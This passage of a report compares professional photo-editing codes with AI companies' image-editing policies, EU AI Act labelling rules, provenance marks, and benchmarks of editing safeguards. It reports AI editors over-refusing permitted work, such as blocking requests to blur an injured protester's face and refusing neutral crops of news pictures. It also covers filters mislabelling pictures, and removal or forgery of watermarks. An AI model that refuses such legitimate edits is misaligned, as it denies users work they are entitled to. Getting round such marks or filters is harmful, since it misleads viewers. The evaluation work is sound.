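The widest gap is over generative upscaling. World Press Photo bans AI enlargers, but none of the five companies' policies has a rule about detail that a model invents while enlarging a picture. Whoever sharpened the frame of Alex Pretti's shooting may have wanted a clearer view, and if so, would not have broken any of Google's rules that depend on an intent to deceive. Google says in its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* that Gemini itself should not produce harmful factual errors, including "inaccurate news about ongoing violence". That comes closer to covering the invented gun, but the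 system would have to detect that it had invented one.

The companies' rules can also be stricter than forensic standards, depending on who the user is. Black Forest Labs bans the use of its models for any "surveillance or law enforcement purpose", and OpenAI requires its approval for law enforcement uses. A police examiner who used one of these companies' models to brighten a number plate could therefore break the company's rules, even if SWGDE would accept the result.

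The professional codes differ on colourising. Electron microscopes record no colour, so scientists often add some to tell structures apart and say so in the legend. A news photographer who coloured a black-and-white picture would be adding something the camera had not recorded. In a family album, a plausible guess at the colour of a grandmother's dress is usually good enough, but a historian shouldn't use guessed colours to identify a uniform.

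The companies' rules come closest to the professional codes on edits that change an expression. Opening the eyes of a brother who blinked in a family photo is the same kind of operation as putting tears on Levy Armstrong's face, and AP would reject both. OpenAI would ask whether the brother had agreed and whether anyone could be confused. Most families would consider the edit a favour, but it's still a substantive alteration because the picture now shows his eyes open at a moment when they were shut.

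Adding an object is routine in advertising. Customers won't mind if a furniture shop adds a lamp to a photo of a table, but they would mind if it added a drawer that the table doesn't have. The companies rely on their general rules on deception to distinguish these cases.

### Sorting by operation or by purpose

The professional codes sort edits mostly by what someone does to the picture and whether they declare it. AI companies sort them mostly by what the picture shows, whether the people in it consented and what the user wants it for. None of the five company policies mentions brightness, cropping, cloning or enlargement.

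The companies organise their safety work in a similar way. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5, it grouped its requests under headings such as sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm and politics. Google's guidelines for Gemini use similar categories. Some rules instead target a particular kind of edit, usually after it has caused trouble. In Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), xAI describes measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis".

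A rule about which edits are allowed is easy to check if the original image is available. World Press Photo's analysts can see that an object was removed without knowing why the photographer removed it. The rule also catches small, plausible changes that people thought were harmless. Its weakness is that a customer tidying a holiday picture would break it just as a photographer hiding evidence would.

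Another gap in the professional codes is sexualised pictures that aren't presented as photographs, which the codes cover only through general duties of respect. The companies' rules address such pictures directly. OpenAI's ban on non-consensual intimate content, for example, applies even if a caption says "made with AI".

Companies have more trouble with edits of ordinary subjects, such as a grey band on a blot, the water level in an empty street or a dent in a car door, because these don't belong to any sensitive category. OpenAI bans academic dishonesty, so an author who knowingly uses its editor to erase a band breaks its policy. An author who erases the band thinking it is a stain probably doesn't, but a journal would object to the altered figure in either case.

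Rules based on an image's subject can also block harmless work. Adobe bans making explicit nudity with its generative features and lists no exception for art. In *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines* (2022), on the company's user forum, a photographer of classic nudes whose work has been shown in museums complained of being unable to use the AI tools on such pictures. The professional codes would not stop that photographer from removing sensor dust from a nude. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* forbid "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", which would rule out much political satire.

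Google's rules are more flexible and may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This could help a museum or a documentary maker, but someone has to decide when an exception applies, and users can't be sure in advance.

AI companies' rules can prohibit even a cosmetic edit because of its purpose. OpenAI's and Black Forest Labs' policies both prohibit use for political campaigning. Read literally, they bar a volunteer from using the companies' image editors to brighten a council candidate's portrait for a campaign leaflet, although AP would allow the same adjustment in a news picture of the candidate.

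Users usually tell an AI system what edit they want, but seldom why. Someone who asks it to add a crack to a photograph of a plate may be planning to demand a refund, illustrating a pottery lesson or designing a film poster. OpenAI's software checks the request and the uploaded picture together for signs of a "malicious" edit, but a dishonest customer has no reason to mention the refund. Many of the companies' rules therefore depend on facts that their systems can't detect, while the professional codes rely on facts that someone can check by comparing the original and edited files.

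The two approaches also differ in who must declare an edit. Journals expect the author to explain a non-linear adjustment, and forensic examiners write their own logs. AI companies often attach provenance records automatically, and Adobe, SpaceXSI and Black Forest Labs forbid customers to remove them. Customers often have no duty to mention the edit. OpenAI told users in April that they need not credit the company, but could do so to clarify how they had made a picture.

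### Who checks consent?

Consent is even harder to check than purpose. Black Forest Labs requires documented consent for sexual or degrading depictions, much as medical journals do for pictures of patients. But when a customer runs a downloaded model at home, nobody at the company sees the picture or the consent form. The policy also covers modified versions of its models, where consent is just as hard to check.

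OpenAI's Sora app, which has since closed, required users who uploaded a photograph of other people to attest that everyone in it had consented (OpenAI, *Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). This may have made honest users think about consent, but dishonest users could attest falsely.

Sora's "characters" feature gave the depicted person more control. People could register their own likeness, choose who could use it and withdraw permission at any time. They could see and delete any video that included them, even other users' drafts. They could also choose a stricter setting that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations, so it addressed indignity as well as deception. These controls could not help a stranger in someone else's photograph who had never registered.

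Google has a page where people can report misuse of their likeness after another user has "generated or altered" their image with the Gemini app without their explicit consent. They must be at least 18, sign in with a personal Google account, upload the picture and prove their identity with a selfie. They can't submit the form if Google's software finds that the company's AI did not make the picture.

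If Google upholds the complaint, it may block or restrict the account of the person who made the picture. Removing the picture requires a separate request. News agencies withdrew the Princess of Wales's portrait within hours, but a woman who appears in an edited picture can act only after somebody shows it to her, and she then has to file both the complaint and the removal request.

Google's description of misuse is also broader than it first appears. In a passage on enforcement, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of a privacy violation. Taken literally, that would cover cropping a friend out of a group picture. Like OpenAI's service terms, it gives the company grounds to act against almost any edit of another person but gives customers little guidance on which edits are acceptable.

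### The case for broad rules

Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, defended permissive rules when ChatGPT gained a new image generator in March 2025. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), she argued that staff at AI companies should not be the "arbiters" of what people may create, because they can't foresee most good uses and can easily notice the harm a picture might do while overlooking the pictures their rules prevent people from making.

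Her examples concerned over-refusal, which means declining a request the system should have carried out. The model had previously refused to make someone in a picture heavier, or to make a person's eyes look more Asian. Jang pointed out that these refusals implied there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. A rule against altering a person's features suits a news agency, but it would have the same effect if an AI model followed it.

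Many customers also have no original event to represent faithfully. OpenAI's *Creating images* (2025) suggests uses such as campaign pictures for marketers, workflow diagrams for sales staff and illustrations for training guides. An advertiser who had to follow AP's code could not remove a scratch from a photographed shoe. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI reported that artists valued making videos from uploaded pictures of real people. It still limited that feature to a small group at first, so that it could watch for misuse before releasing it to everyone. Restricting access lets a company experiment without banning a whole kind of edit.

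These are good reasons not to impose a photojournalist's code on everyone, but they are weaker when an edit benefits the user and harms someone else. The women in Grok's bikini pictures were real, whereas Jang's worry was about people weighing small everyday pleasures against hypothetical disasters. She also favoured letting people opt out of being depicted, partly to avoid deciding who was important enough to protect. A reader commenting on her post asked what opt-outs "normal" people would have. An ordinary person is unlikely to know that she should opt out until a picture of her is circulating.

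In July, OpenAI's written guidance prohibited edits that make someone look heavier unless the person depicted had explicitly consented. Four months earlier, Jang had used the same kind of request as an example of needless refusal. Neither position works for every picture. A woman may want to see how she would look with more weight, but a classmate who makes the same edit to her photograph may be bullying her.

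OpenAI says in its usage policies that they are "no substitute" for professional duties. That is adequate for an AP photographer, who must follow the agency's code whatever edits ChatGPT allows. But the car park owner has no professional code, so if he asks an AI editor to sharpen a number plate, the company's policy may be the only rules he has agreed to. That policy doesn't cover characters the editor invents.

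## Which edits must be disclosed, and do labels work?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide AI image editors to mark many AI edits in a form that software can read. Organisations that publish realistic AI fakes must label them visibly. Private individuals don't have to, so the car park's owner could post his sharpened picture of the number plate without a label.

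### Article 50 step by step

The Act gives these duties to two kinds of actor. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. The duties then apply in this order:

1. The provider must mark the pictures that its system generates or manipulates, and must give people a way to detect the marks.
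2. It need not mark a picture if the system only assisted with standard editing, or did not substantially alter the input or its meaning. A third exemption covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.
3. If the result is a deepfake, the deployer must disclose this visibly, at the latest when a person first sees the picture. The same exemption for criminal investigations applies.

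Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Deployers had no extra time, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

The Act itself gives little detail about particular edits. The guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) give examples, but they aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).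 By 5 November, the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. They had therefore probably been formally adopted by then, although the page gives no date.

### Which edits need a mark

The guidelines define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent. The guidelines' examples allow more than the news codes do.

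| Edit | Must the provider mark it? | News rules |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction, minor colour changes | No | Usually allowed |
| Removing red eye | No | AP bans it |
| Blurring a face | No | AP rarely allows it |
| Deleting a background | No | AP bans it |
| Colourising a black-and-white picture | No | Adds something the camera did not record |
| Filling in the edge of a frame | No | World Press Photo bans it |
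| Removing, replacing or inserting a person or object | Yes, if it changes the meaning and substance | Banned |
| Replacing or substantially modifying a face | Yes | Banned |
| Changing a person's body shape or skin colour | Yes | Banned |
| Extreme darkening that changes the message | Yes | Banned if it hides content |

The Commission's May draft would have required providers to mark colourised pictures, according to the law firm Covington (2026), but the Commission dropped that requirement in July. The draft also required marking for object removal and face alteration. The July text limits this to removals that change the meaning and "substantial" changes to a face. Both versions exempted noise reduction and minor colour changes.

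The exemption for colourising is hard to defend because viewers can't see that a model estimated the colour of a coat, as they can see that someone has blurred a face. Deleting a background is a substantive alteration too. In the arrest photograph it might remove the other officers, so viewers would think the woman had faced only one. The guidelines' general test would probably require a mark in that case, but their list of examples exempts background deletion.

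The list also exempts sharpening "for enhanced clarity" and filling in pixels for the same purpose. A generative enlarger does both, but it also generates new content, which standard editing is not supposed to involve. If it turns a blurry phone into a handgun, as in the frame of Alex Pretti's shooting, it has replaced an object in a way that changes the meaning. The edit then needs a mark, but the program can't reliably detect that it drew the wrong object.

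A provider whose editor can make both minor and major changes needs to mark only the major ones. To use this exemption, the provider must classify each edit separately, and the user's typed instruction doesn't reliably show which kind it is. "Brighten the street" sounds exempt, but Zhao and Brown found that such requests sometimes added people to the background. The exemption doesn't forbid marking minor edits, so a cautious provider could mark everything its generative editor produces. This would cover the pictures with added people, but also thousands in which nothing important had changed.

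Article 50 covers only AI. Allan Detrich removed poles, wires and a pair of legs from his newspaper photographs with ordinary software, and nobody would have to mark those pictures today. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms, is broader in one respect. Covington points out that its provisions on misleading media apply whatever technology was used to make the media.

### When an organisation must label a deepfake

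The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic picture of an invented person can count, though a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

If a European ministry posted the crying picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, it would have to label it, because the picture shows a real person at a real event and the tears look authentic. This would apply even if the ministry meant no deception, since the deployer's intention is irrelevant under the guidelines. Under the guidelines, deployers should also consider children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead. Zach Henry made a similar point when he remarked that people's grandparents might not recognise the picture as a meme.

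Calling it satire would not remove the duty to disclose either. An evidently satirical or artistic work still needs a notice, though the deployer may place it where it doesn't spoil the work. If a deepfake is both informative and creative, the ordinary labelling rule applies. The White House reported an actual arrest in its caption, so the ministry's version would need an ordinary label.

Under the guidelines, some edits change too little to create a deepfake, such as lighting adjustments, cosmetic enhancements and the removal of a passer-by from the background. But the guidelines warn that substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic image may change how authentic it seems. A hotel could therefore remove a stranger from a picture of its beach without a label, while a newspaper that removed a bystander from the arrest photograph might need one. Newspapers can publish AI-written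 text without a label if an editor reviews it and somebody takes responsibility for it, but the Act has no such exception for pictures.

A similar distinction applies to advertising. A car maker may show a real car against a generated landscape without a label if the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car. A generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can be a deepfake. By that reasoning, the furniture shop in the earlier example could add a lamp beside its table, but not a drawer the table lacks.

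Labelling a picture doesn't make it lawful. The separate EU ban on nudification still applies to a labelled nude, as do rules on privacy and consent. Social networks that only pass on other people's pictures are not deployers, so Article 50 does not require them to label anything, but the Commission encourages them to keep any marks the pictures already carry.

### How the Code of Practice works

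Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026. Providers who follow it mark each picture with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, which can remain when somebody removes the metadata.

Providers who sign the Code must also:

- offer a detector, normally free of charge, to anyone who may see the pictures;
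- try to keep the metadata that an uploaded picture already has;
- forbid users to remove or tamper with metadata marks on purpose.

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate.

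These commitments are weaker for models that people download. A signature proves where a record came from only if the signing key stays secret, and users can extract a key from a program on their own computer. The Code therefore relaxes its key-protection rule for these programs. If the model has an open-source licence, its maker only has to advise users against removing the marks.

Deployers who sign the Code must put an "AI" icon, or an equivalent label, where people will notice it without clicking, such as the top right corner of a picture. The EU's free icons include one that adds the word "generated" and another that adds "modified". Researchers tested designs in several member states, and people noticed and understood the versions with words significantly better. The Code gives no figures, but says the study will be published.

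The words are optional, and so is a further note saying what AI changed, such as a face. On the crying picture, this note would matter more than the icon, because a viewer who saw only "AI" or "modified" might assume that someone had improved the lighting and still believe the tears were real.

### Recording the kind of edit

The Code encourages providers to record the type of operation, such as object removal, in a picture's metadata. It does not name a format, but the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says that only C2PA's standard meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata.

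C2PA's record lists actions, meaning what somebody did to the file. An action can also carry one of the IPTC's source types, which are labels for the kind of process that produced the content. An accurate record for several versions of the arrest photograph might contain these entries.

| Change | C2PA action | IPTC source type |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten the street with a tone curve | Colour adjustments | Algorithmically-altered media |
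| Trim the frame by hand | Cropped | Human-edited media |
| Paint over a dust spot with a brush | Drawing | Human-edited media |
| Erase the bystander with generative fill | Edited | Composite with trained algorithmic media |
| Generate the whole scene from a typed description | Created | Trained algorithmic media |

The fourth source type is the most useful for generative edits. The IPTC added it for pictures in which a model has filled an area or extended the frame, because its existing term for composites was not specific enough, according to IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting*. The new term lets software distinguish a real photograph with a generated patch from an entirely generated picture.

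The entry does not show whether the patch matters. Covering a speck of dust with generative fill can produce the same two entries as covering a gun. The action for cropping records that somebody cut away part of the content, but not whether that part showed pavement or an officer with a baton.

One source type does depend on a judgement about content. IPTC's *Algorithmically-altered media* (2022) covers changes by an algorithm, such as sharpening, "without changing the main content of the media". If an editing program applies this term automatically after sharpening, the label is true only if the sharpening left the main content unchanged. That is usually a safe assumption for a fixed filter with mild settings. A generative enlarger could change the main content, and the false label would then carry a valid signature.

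### Meta's "Made with AI" labels

In 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced a label that depended partly on such entries. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, had recommended in February that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead people instead of removing it. In May, Meta began adding the label "Made with AI" when it detected industry-standard AI indicators in a file or when users disclosed that they had used AI, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*.

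Photographers soon found Meta's AI label on real photographs. PetaPixel's tests showed that using Adobe's generative fill on even a "tiny speck" triggered it, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. Meta acknowledged that retouching tools had added AI indicators to pictures with only minor changes. It changed the label to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation.

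The new wording was less misleading, but what triggered the label stayed much the same. Clicking the label still brought up the words "made with AI", now with an explanation that the picture might be wholly generated or only edited (Digital Camera World, *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash*), so viewers still could not tell which.

The Board's recommendation concerned media that could mislead, but Meta's software looked for signs that somebody had used an AI tool. A model had filled in the speck, so the signs were accurate, but the label wrongly applied a fact about that one patch to the whole photograph.

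A rule about tools can work well in a contest. World Press Photo disqualifies any picture edited with generative fill, and entrants know this before they edit. Photographers on Instagram had not entered a contest, and they could lose clients over a label that seemed to say a computer had made their work. Most of them would have avoided the label under the EU's guidelines, which don't require a mark for removing dust spots. But if Adobe's software added a mark anyway, a social network that labelled every marked file would repeat Meta's mistake.

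Meta has since used a higher threshold for some advertisements. It labels images that advertisers have created or "significantly edited" with its own generative tools, for example by generating a new background. For other companies' tools, Meta refers only to images "created or edited" with AI. Meta knows what its own tools did to an image, but for images made with other tools it depends on those companies' marks, many of which show only that AI was involved.

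### How marks get lost

A mark can't inform viewers if it is lost before the picture reaches them. Signed metadata is easy to lose because it is stored in the file alongside the picture. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without it. DLA Piper describes how a company's picture may pass from one AI tool to another, then through a content management system, an image library and an agency before publication. Any of these can overwrite or drop the metadata.

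Small losses of metadata add up over several steps. If each of five steps keeps the metadata 90% of the time, 59% of pictures still have it at the end. At 70% per step, only 17% do.

A watermark should last longer because it is in the pixels. Under the Code, the marks and detectors together should withstand recompression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, and printing and scanning, as far as this is technically feasible. They should also work after somebody has blurred a face for privacy. But the Code sets no minimum survival rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their marks against internal ones, so two companies' results may not be comparable.

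People who want to deceive others will also try to remove the marks. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can do the opposite and copy a watermark onto it, so that a detector classifies it as AI-made. The Code tells providers to assess both attacks. For pictures without marks, it allows forensic detectors that look for other traces of AI, but describes them as not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

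Even a surviving watermark can be hard to read. The Intercept got two different results from Google's SynthID detector for the crying picture. The IPTC notes that most detectors also recognise only their own company's marks, so a fact-checker may have to upload a picture to several. Providers who sign the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is a signpost, a readable mark that shows which company's detector to use.

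### What labels do to belief

A label can fail to undo a fake's effect even when viewers see it. In Nash's experiment with the Olympic torch relay, the faked picture raised people's estimates of the number of protesters even when it carried a prominent note. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that AI edits produced false memories even when labelled. Only half of the pictures in their edited set had changed, so a general label did little to help people decide which details to doubt. The "Made with AI" label had the same weakness. Labels on retouched photos of bodies have also done little for viewers.

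These experiments provide little evidence on whether a label would stop someone from sharing a picture, which matters for a fake that spreads within hours. A label could reduce sharing among people who don't want to mislead their friends, but it would do less to deter those who share a picture because it mocks an opponent.

Labels can also affect how people see pictures without them. Suppose a social network labels every picture in which it finds a mark. Of 1,000 pictures, 100 have been substantively altered by AI, 200 have trivial AI edits such as dust removal, and 700 have no AI edits. Which pictures get labeled depends on which edits get marks and how many marks survive.

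| Which edits get marks | Marks that survive | Labelled pictures | Labelled pictures with a substantive alteration | Unlabelled pictures with a substantive alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI edit | 60% | 180 | 60 (33%) | 40 of 820 (4.9%) |
| Substantive edits only | 60% | 60 | 60 (100%) | 40 of 940 (4.3%) |
| Substantive edits only | 20% | 20 | 20 (100%) | 80 of 980 (8.2%) |

In the first row, two out of three labels are on pictures whose content has not changed. People may learn to ignore such a label, or wrongly distrust photographers whose pictures carry it. Exempting trivial edits solves this without making unlabelled pictures any less reliable. This is the best argument for exempting standard editing, provided that software can tell which edits are trivial.

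In the third row, 8.2% of unlabelled pictures have a substantive alteration, compared with 10% of all pictures, so a missing label is almost no evidence that a picture is authentic. Real feeds could be worse than this example, because people who mean to deceive have the most reason to remove marks.

Wrong labels could also do damage. A false AI label on a genuine photograph of a flood would invite suspicion, and in the experiment on disaster pictures, that kind of suspicion was associated with less support for climate action.

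Bontcheva and colleagues say that disclosure is meant to inform people of a picture's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Most viewers want to know whether they can trust the picture. An AI label could be required when an honest designer uses AI to extend the sky above a real protest, but it would not be required when a dishonest one doubles the crowd with scissors and glue.

Marks may be more useful to people who check pictures for a living. MS NOW took the altered portrait of Alex Pretti from the internet without knowing it had been edited. If the editing tool had added a watermark that survived, a producer could have found it with a detector before the broadcast and looked for the original. If the detector had found nothing, the portrait could still have been altered, so the producer would still have needed to ask where it came from.

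## How do editing systems respond to risky requests?

A label can help only after an editing system has made a picture. Companies also use software that checks each request and blocks some edits. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EditSafetyBench, a test of how these checks behave.

### Nine instructions for 660 pictures

The researchers took 660 images from an existing collection, with 30 safe and 30 unsafe images for each of 11 kinds of risk, such as violence, hate, sexual content, deception and politics. To get clear cases, they scored the images with OpenAI's moderation software, then chose the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe ones with the highest.

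Each image went to four editing systems with the same nine instructions. Three neutral instructions asked the system to improve the quality, adjust the brightness and contrast, or crop the image. Three protective ones asked for changes such as blurring private or identifying details. The other three asked the system to add harmful content, or to make the harmful content more prominent or persuasive. Because the wording stayed the same, any difference in how a system responded to safe and unsafe images came from the images.

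The systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor, one online and one running on the researchers' computers. The table shows the share of requests each system blocked.

| Picture and instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen online | Qwen local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe, protective | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
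| Safe, harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe, neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe, protective | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe, harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

Overall, Gemini blocked 87.1% of the harmful instructions and GPT blocked 81.6%. When the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference to whether the systems blocked it. "Vision-blind" is still a little too strong a description, because both systems blocked neutral edits at least twice as often when the picture was unsafe as when it was safe.

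The image's effect on whether an edit was allowed also varied by subject. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images in the sexual category but 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. In the hate category, it allowed 65.9% of edits to safe images and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because software for recognising nudity has had longer to mature. The systems also differed, with GPT allowing 70.4% of edits to unsafe political images and Gemini allowing 34.8%.

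All four systems date from 2025, and both Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones, so these rates may not apply to the editors customers use now.

### Refusing to hide what is harmful

Gemini and GPT blocked about a fifth of the requests to obscure or soften unsafe images. They refused to brighten or crop the same images only slightly more often, so asking to reduce the harm made little difference. This over-refusal can block legitimate uses. For example, someone with a photograph of an injured protester may want to blur his face before sending it to a lawyer.

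Harmless pictures could also set off the checks if their subject resembled a risky one. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 200 everyday photographs from another collection. Gemini blocked 3.6% of the neutral and protective edits to these photographs and GPT blocked 0.7%, both well below their rates for the safe images in the main test. Edits to news photographs are likely to be blocked more often than edits to holiday snaps, since many news photographs show police, weapons or crowds.

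EditSafetyBench recorded whether a system returned an image, but not what the image showed. One protective instruction asked for a version "safer for a general audience". A system could comply by adding a visible blur or, more deceptively, by painting a weapon out of the scene. The benchmark counts both as allowing the edit, so the four-fifths counted as successful may include some deceptive images.

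### Should an editor brighten a violent picture?

EditSafetyBench counts blocking a neutral edit to an unsafe image as a success. Yang and colleagues call this choice "debatable", since the harmful content already exists and a crop may not add to it. They count it as a success because improving the quality of a harmful picture could help it spread.

That reasoning works for an intimate picture shared without consent but is much weaker for violence. AP would let a photographer moderately brighten a picture of a shooting, and SWGDE would let a forensic examiner go further. The benchmark's definition of political content includes politicians, ballot boxes and protests, so it could cover a picture of a protester's arrest, and a system could then earn credit for refusing to crop that picture.

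The benchmark measures over-refusal by averaging the block rates for three kinds of benign request, which gives 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT. Counting neutral edits to unsafe images as benign too would raise these figures to 16.6% and 14.2%. Neither scoring method suits every category. A better one would reward systems for refusing to sharpen a non-consensual nude and penalise them for refusing to brighten a war photograph.

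### OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI published its own results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026. The model's safeguards now assess the request and the uploaded picture together as well as separately. The safeguards summary in *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's card for the previous version, doesn't list a joint check. Adding one is a sensible response to the weakness that EditSafetyBench found in the older GPT system, although OpenAI doesn't report how much it helped.

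The company tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. Each prompt could lead to a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image that reached the user. These are the results for the main model, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
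| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The previous version showed unsafe images for 1.64% of the prompts, but the improvement could be due to chance. In most categories the usual outcome was a safe image, which EditSafetyBench would have counted as an allowed request. The two tests' percentages therefore can't be compared.

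The last column looks reassuring partly because so many prompts produced nothing that needed blocking. For wrongdoing, about 13% of prompts led to a block or an unsafe image, and the user saw the image in more than a fifth of those cases. For sexual content, the user saw the image in fewer than 1% of such cases. Some of the samples may be small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. If that was the sample size, the true rate of unsafe images reaching users could be several per cent, even though none reached them in the test.

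Evidence tampering has no category of its own. The wrongdoing category may include some fraud, but the card doesn't describe how the system handled a false dent, an altered receipt or an erased band on a blot. The "Other" category includes religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, the nearest match to the crying picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

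The card also does not report how often the system refuses acceptable requests. Every prompt was meant to produce a forbidden image, so a system that refused everything would have shown no unsafe images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a newer card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

### Can a filter follow a different policy?

A newspaper and a children's website need different rules about violent pictures. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), Piao, Yan and colleagues tested whether safety filters can adapt to such differences. For their benchmark, SafeEditBench, they used Google's Nano Banana to make a safe version of each harmful picture by changing only the offending part. People then labelled 62 pairs under each of five written policies. The most permissive policy allowed everything, while 59% of the pictures were unsafe under the strictest, which banned even kissing.

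Each filter checked whether a picture violated a given policy. The F1 score combines how many violations a filter catches with how often the pictures it flags are real violations, and a perfect score is 100. No picture can violate the most permissive policy, so the score for that policy is the share of correct answers.

Llama Guard, a widely used filter, labeled nearly everything safe whatever the policy said, so it scored 100 on the most permissive policy and 0 on three of the other four. The best existing filter in the comparison averaged 44, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no special training as a filter, averaged 49. Training that general model on a single policy could make it less flexible. After ordinary training on the most permissive policy, it scored 0 on all the others. Another filter, QwenGuard, rejected a picture of an antique revolver even though the policy explicitly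 allowed guns in museum displays.

These were mostly small models that anyone can download. The results don't show how well a larger system, such as OpenAI's monitor, would follow a new policy.

SafeEditBench's policies also concern only what a picture shows. One of its edits turns a weapon into a camera, which makes the picture safe under them. The AI-sharpened frame of Alex Pretti's shooting did roughly the reverse, turning his phone into a gun. If somebody replaced an agent's real gun with a camera, the falsified picture would be more likely to pass a content filter than the true one.

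### Changes nobody asked for

A system can also do damage while carrying out a request that every policy allows. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) used six models to make sequences of four edits to celebrity portraits, such as a new hairstyle, a hat or a turned head. They examined about a million images.

The models made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions on average. Flux-Dev made more than 60, while the others averaged between 14 and 28. For example, several models also turned the hair brown when asked for a bob haircut. Almost all the models made more unrequested changes to older faces and to men, especially dark-skinned men. The counts are approximate because they came from an AI model whose labels matched human labels about 80% of the time.

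Faces also became harder to recognise. For most models, a face's similarity to other photographs of the same person fell by 22% to 33% on average over the four edits. The turned heads may explain some of this drop. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, its model card for a newer editor, that a character's appearance is not always perfectly consistent between input and output.

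Editing models can also change a person's skin colour without being asked to. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three downloadable models on 84 portraits, using instructions that didn't mention skin, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. AI judges found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the results, depending on the model. The rate was 72% to 75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for white people.

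Human raters saw less skin lightening than the AI judges did. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 was the lightest, they gave the three models averages of about 3.2 on a sample of 500 images, while the AI judges gave about 3.5 to 3.6. But the human raters also found significant differences between racial groups. The users had not asked for a change in skin tone, which can matter a great deal, as TIME's darkened cover of O. J. Simpson showed.

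Editing systems can also change numbers and lettering by mistake, and one wrong digit on a chart or receipt could matter more than a badly drawn background. *InfoEdit* (2026), a test of infographic editing, ranked GPT-Image-2 best among the models it compared. The paper also lists editing errors, including rewritten text in parts of the graphic that nobody had asked to change.

In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Ilyosbekov's remedy on 1,053 edits by a Qwen model. The remedy is to paste only the requested region of the edited image onto the original. Without pasting, a single edit also altered the rest of the picture. On a subset run at the model's preferred resolution, the error outside the requested region was equivalent to about 20 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Pasting eliminated the error outside that region.

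The difficulty is choosing the region. Jiang and colleagues looked separately at 90 edits with a face or text close to the target. In 48% of these, pasting still changed a face or text that should have stayed the same when software chose the region. Checking each face and piece of text separately cut this to 2%, but the system then made no edit in about a third of cases.

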